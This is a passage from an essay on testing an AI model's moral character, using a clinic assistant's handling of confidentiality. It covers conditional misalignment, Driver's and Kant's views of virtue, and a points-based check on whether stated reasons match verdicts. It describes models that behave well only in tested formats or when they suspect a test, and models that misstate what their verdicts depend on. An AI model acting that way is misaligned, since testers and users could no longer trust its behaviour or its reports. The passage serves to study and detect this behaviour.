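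Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. Their models had learned to behave differently in different contexts, and the usual questions covered only the contexts in which they behaved well. The models did not need to recognise that they were being tested. Averages also hid some of the pattern, because results on individual questions sometimes changed in the opposite direction.

So a tester with access to the training data should take formats from it, especially from any part that contained bad examples, as well as imagining what users might write. Once a developer has found the conditions under which a fault returns, training may remove it. Gautam and colleagues used consistency training to bring conditional misalignment close to zero in three open models. But an outside tester usually can't see the training data, and no list of formats will be complete, so a pass is evidence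 only about the formats tested and others like them.

### Whether passing would show character

Suppose the clinic's assistant gives the same verdicts in new formats, changes them when the patient consents, and behaves the same in real use as in tests. Does it have the trait of respecting confidentiality?

Julia Driver argues in *Uneasy Virtue* (2001) that a virtue is a character trait that systematically produces good consequences, and that having one does not require good motives or knowledge of what makes an action right. On this view, if the assistant reliably protects patients, there is little reason to ask what else is going on inside it.

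The other view, which goes back to Aristotle, is that the assistant must also act for the right reasons. Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) gives the example of a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price, but only because it is good for business. Kant denies that the shopkeeper's conduct has moral worth, although the customers have nothing to complain about.

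This disagreement matters less to a tester than it first seems, because many questions about reasons become questions about behaviour in further cases. A shopkeeper with that motive would probably cheat if cheating became profitable, so his motive affects what he would do. If the assistant protects patients only to avoid legal trouble, the tester can write a case in which disclosure is legal but would still betray the patient. If it protects them only because it suspects a test, comparing its test behaviour with real use should reveal that.

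But a tester can try only a limited number of cases, and two models that agree on all of them may differ on a new one. So even someone who thinks a reliable disposition is enough should want to know the model's reasons, which help predict what it will do in untested cases.

A model's stated reasons are some evidence if the tester checks them. Kilov and colleagues asked models to list the morally relevant features of a case, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each mattered, reach a verdict, and say what further information would help. In their first experiment, 590 people compared answers in pairs and rated GPT-4o's answers above the human ones on four of the five tasks, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer for each case. These ratings show that people found the reasons convincing, but they don't show that the reasons produced the verdicts.

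The points let a tester run a more precise version of Pres and colleagues' test of faithful reasoning. Suppose the assistant gives 60 points to the patient's lack of consent and 30 to the danger at work. The tester then changes one of these facts at a time in new conversations. If adding consent lowers the probability of forbidding disclosure by 5 percentage points, while moving the patient from a desk to a forklift lowers it by 50, the assistant has misdescribed what its verdict depends on. The tester should repeat this in several formats, because consent might strongly affect a model's written advice but barely affect its multiple-choice answers.

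If the stated weights matched the effects in every format, the assistant's reasons would predict its verdicts better than most people's reasons predict theirs. Someone who thinks that acting for a reason also requires understanding it, or caring about the patient, could still deny that the assistant has the virtue. They would need to say what further evidence would change their mind, and nobody has settled what that evidence would be for a language model.
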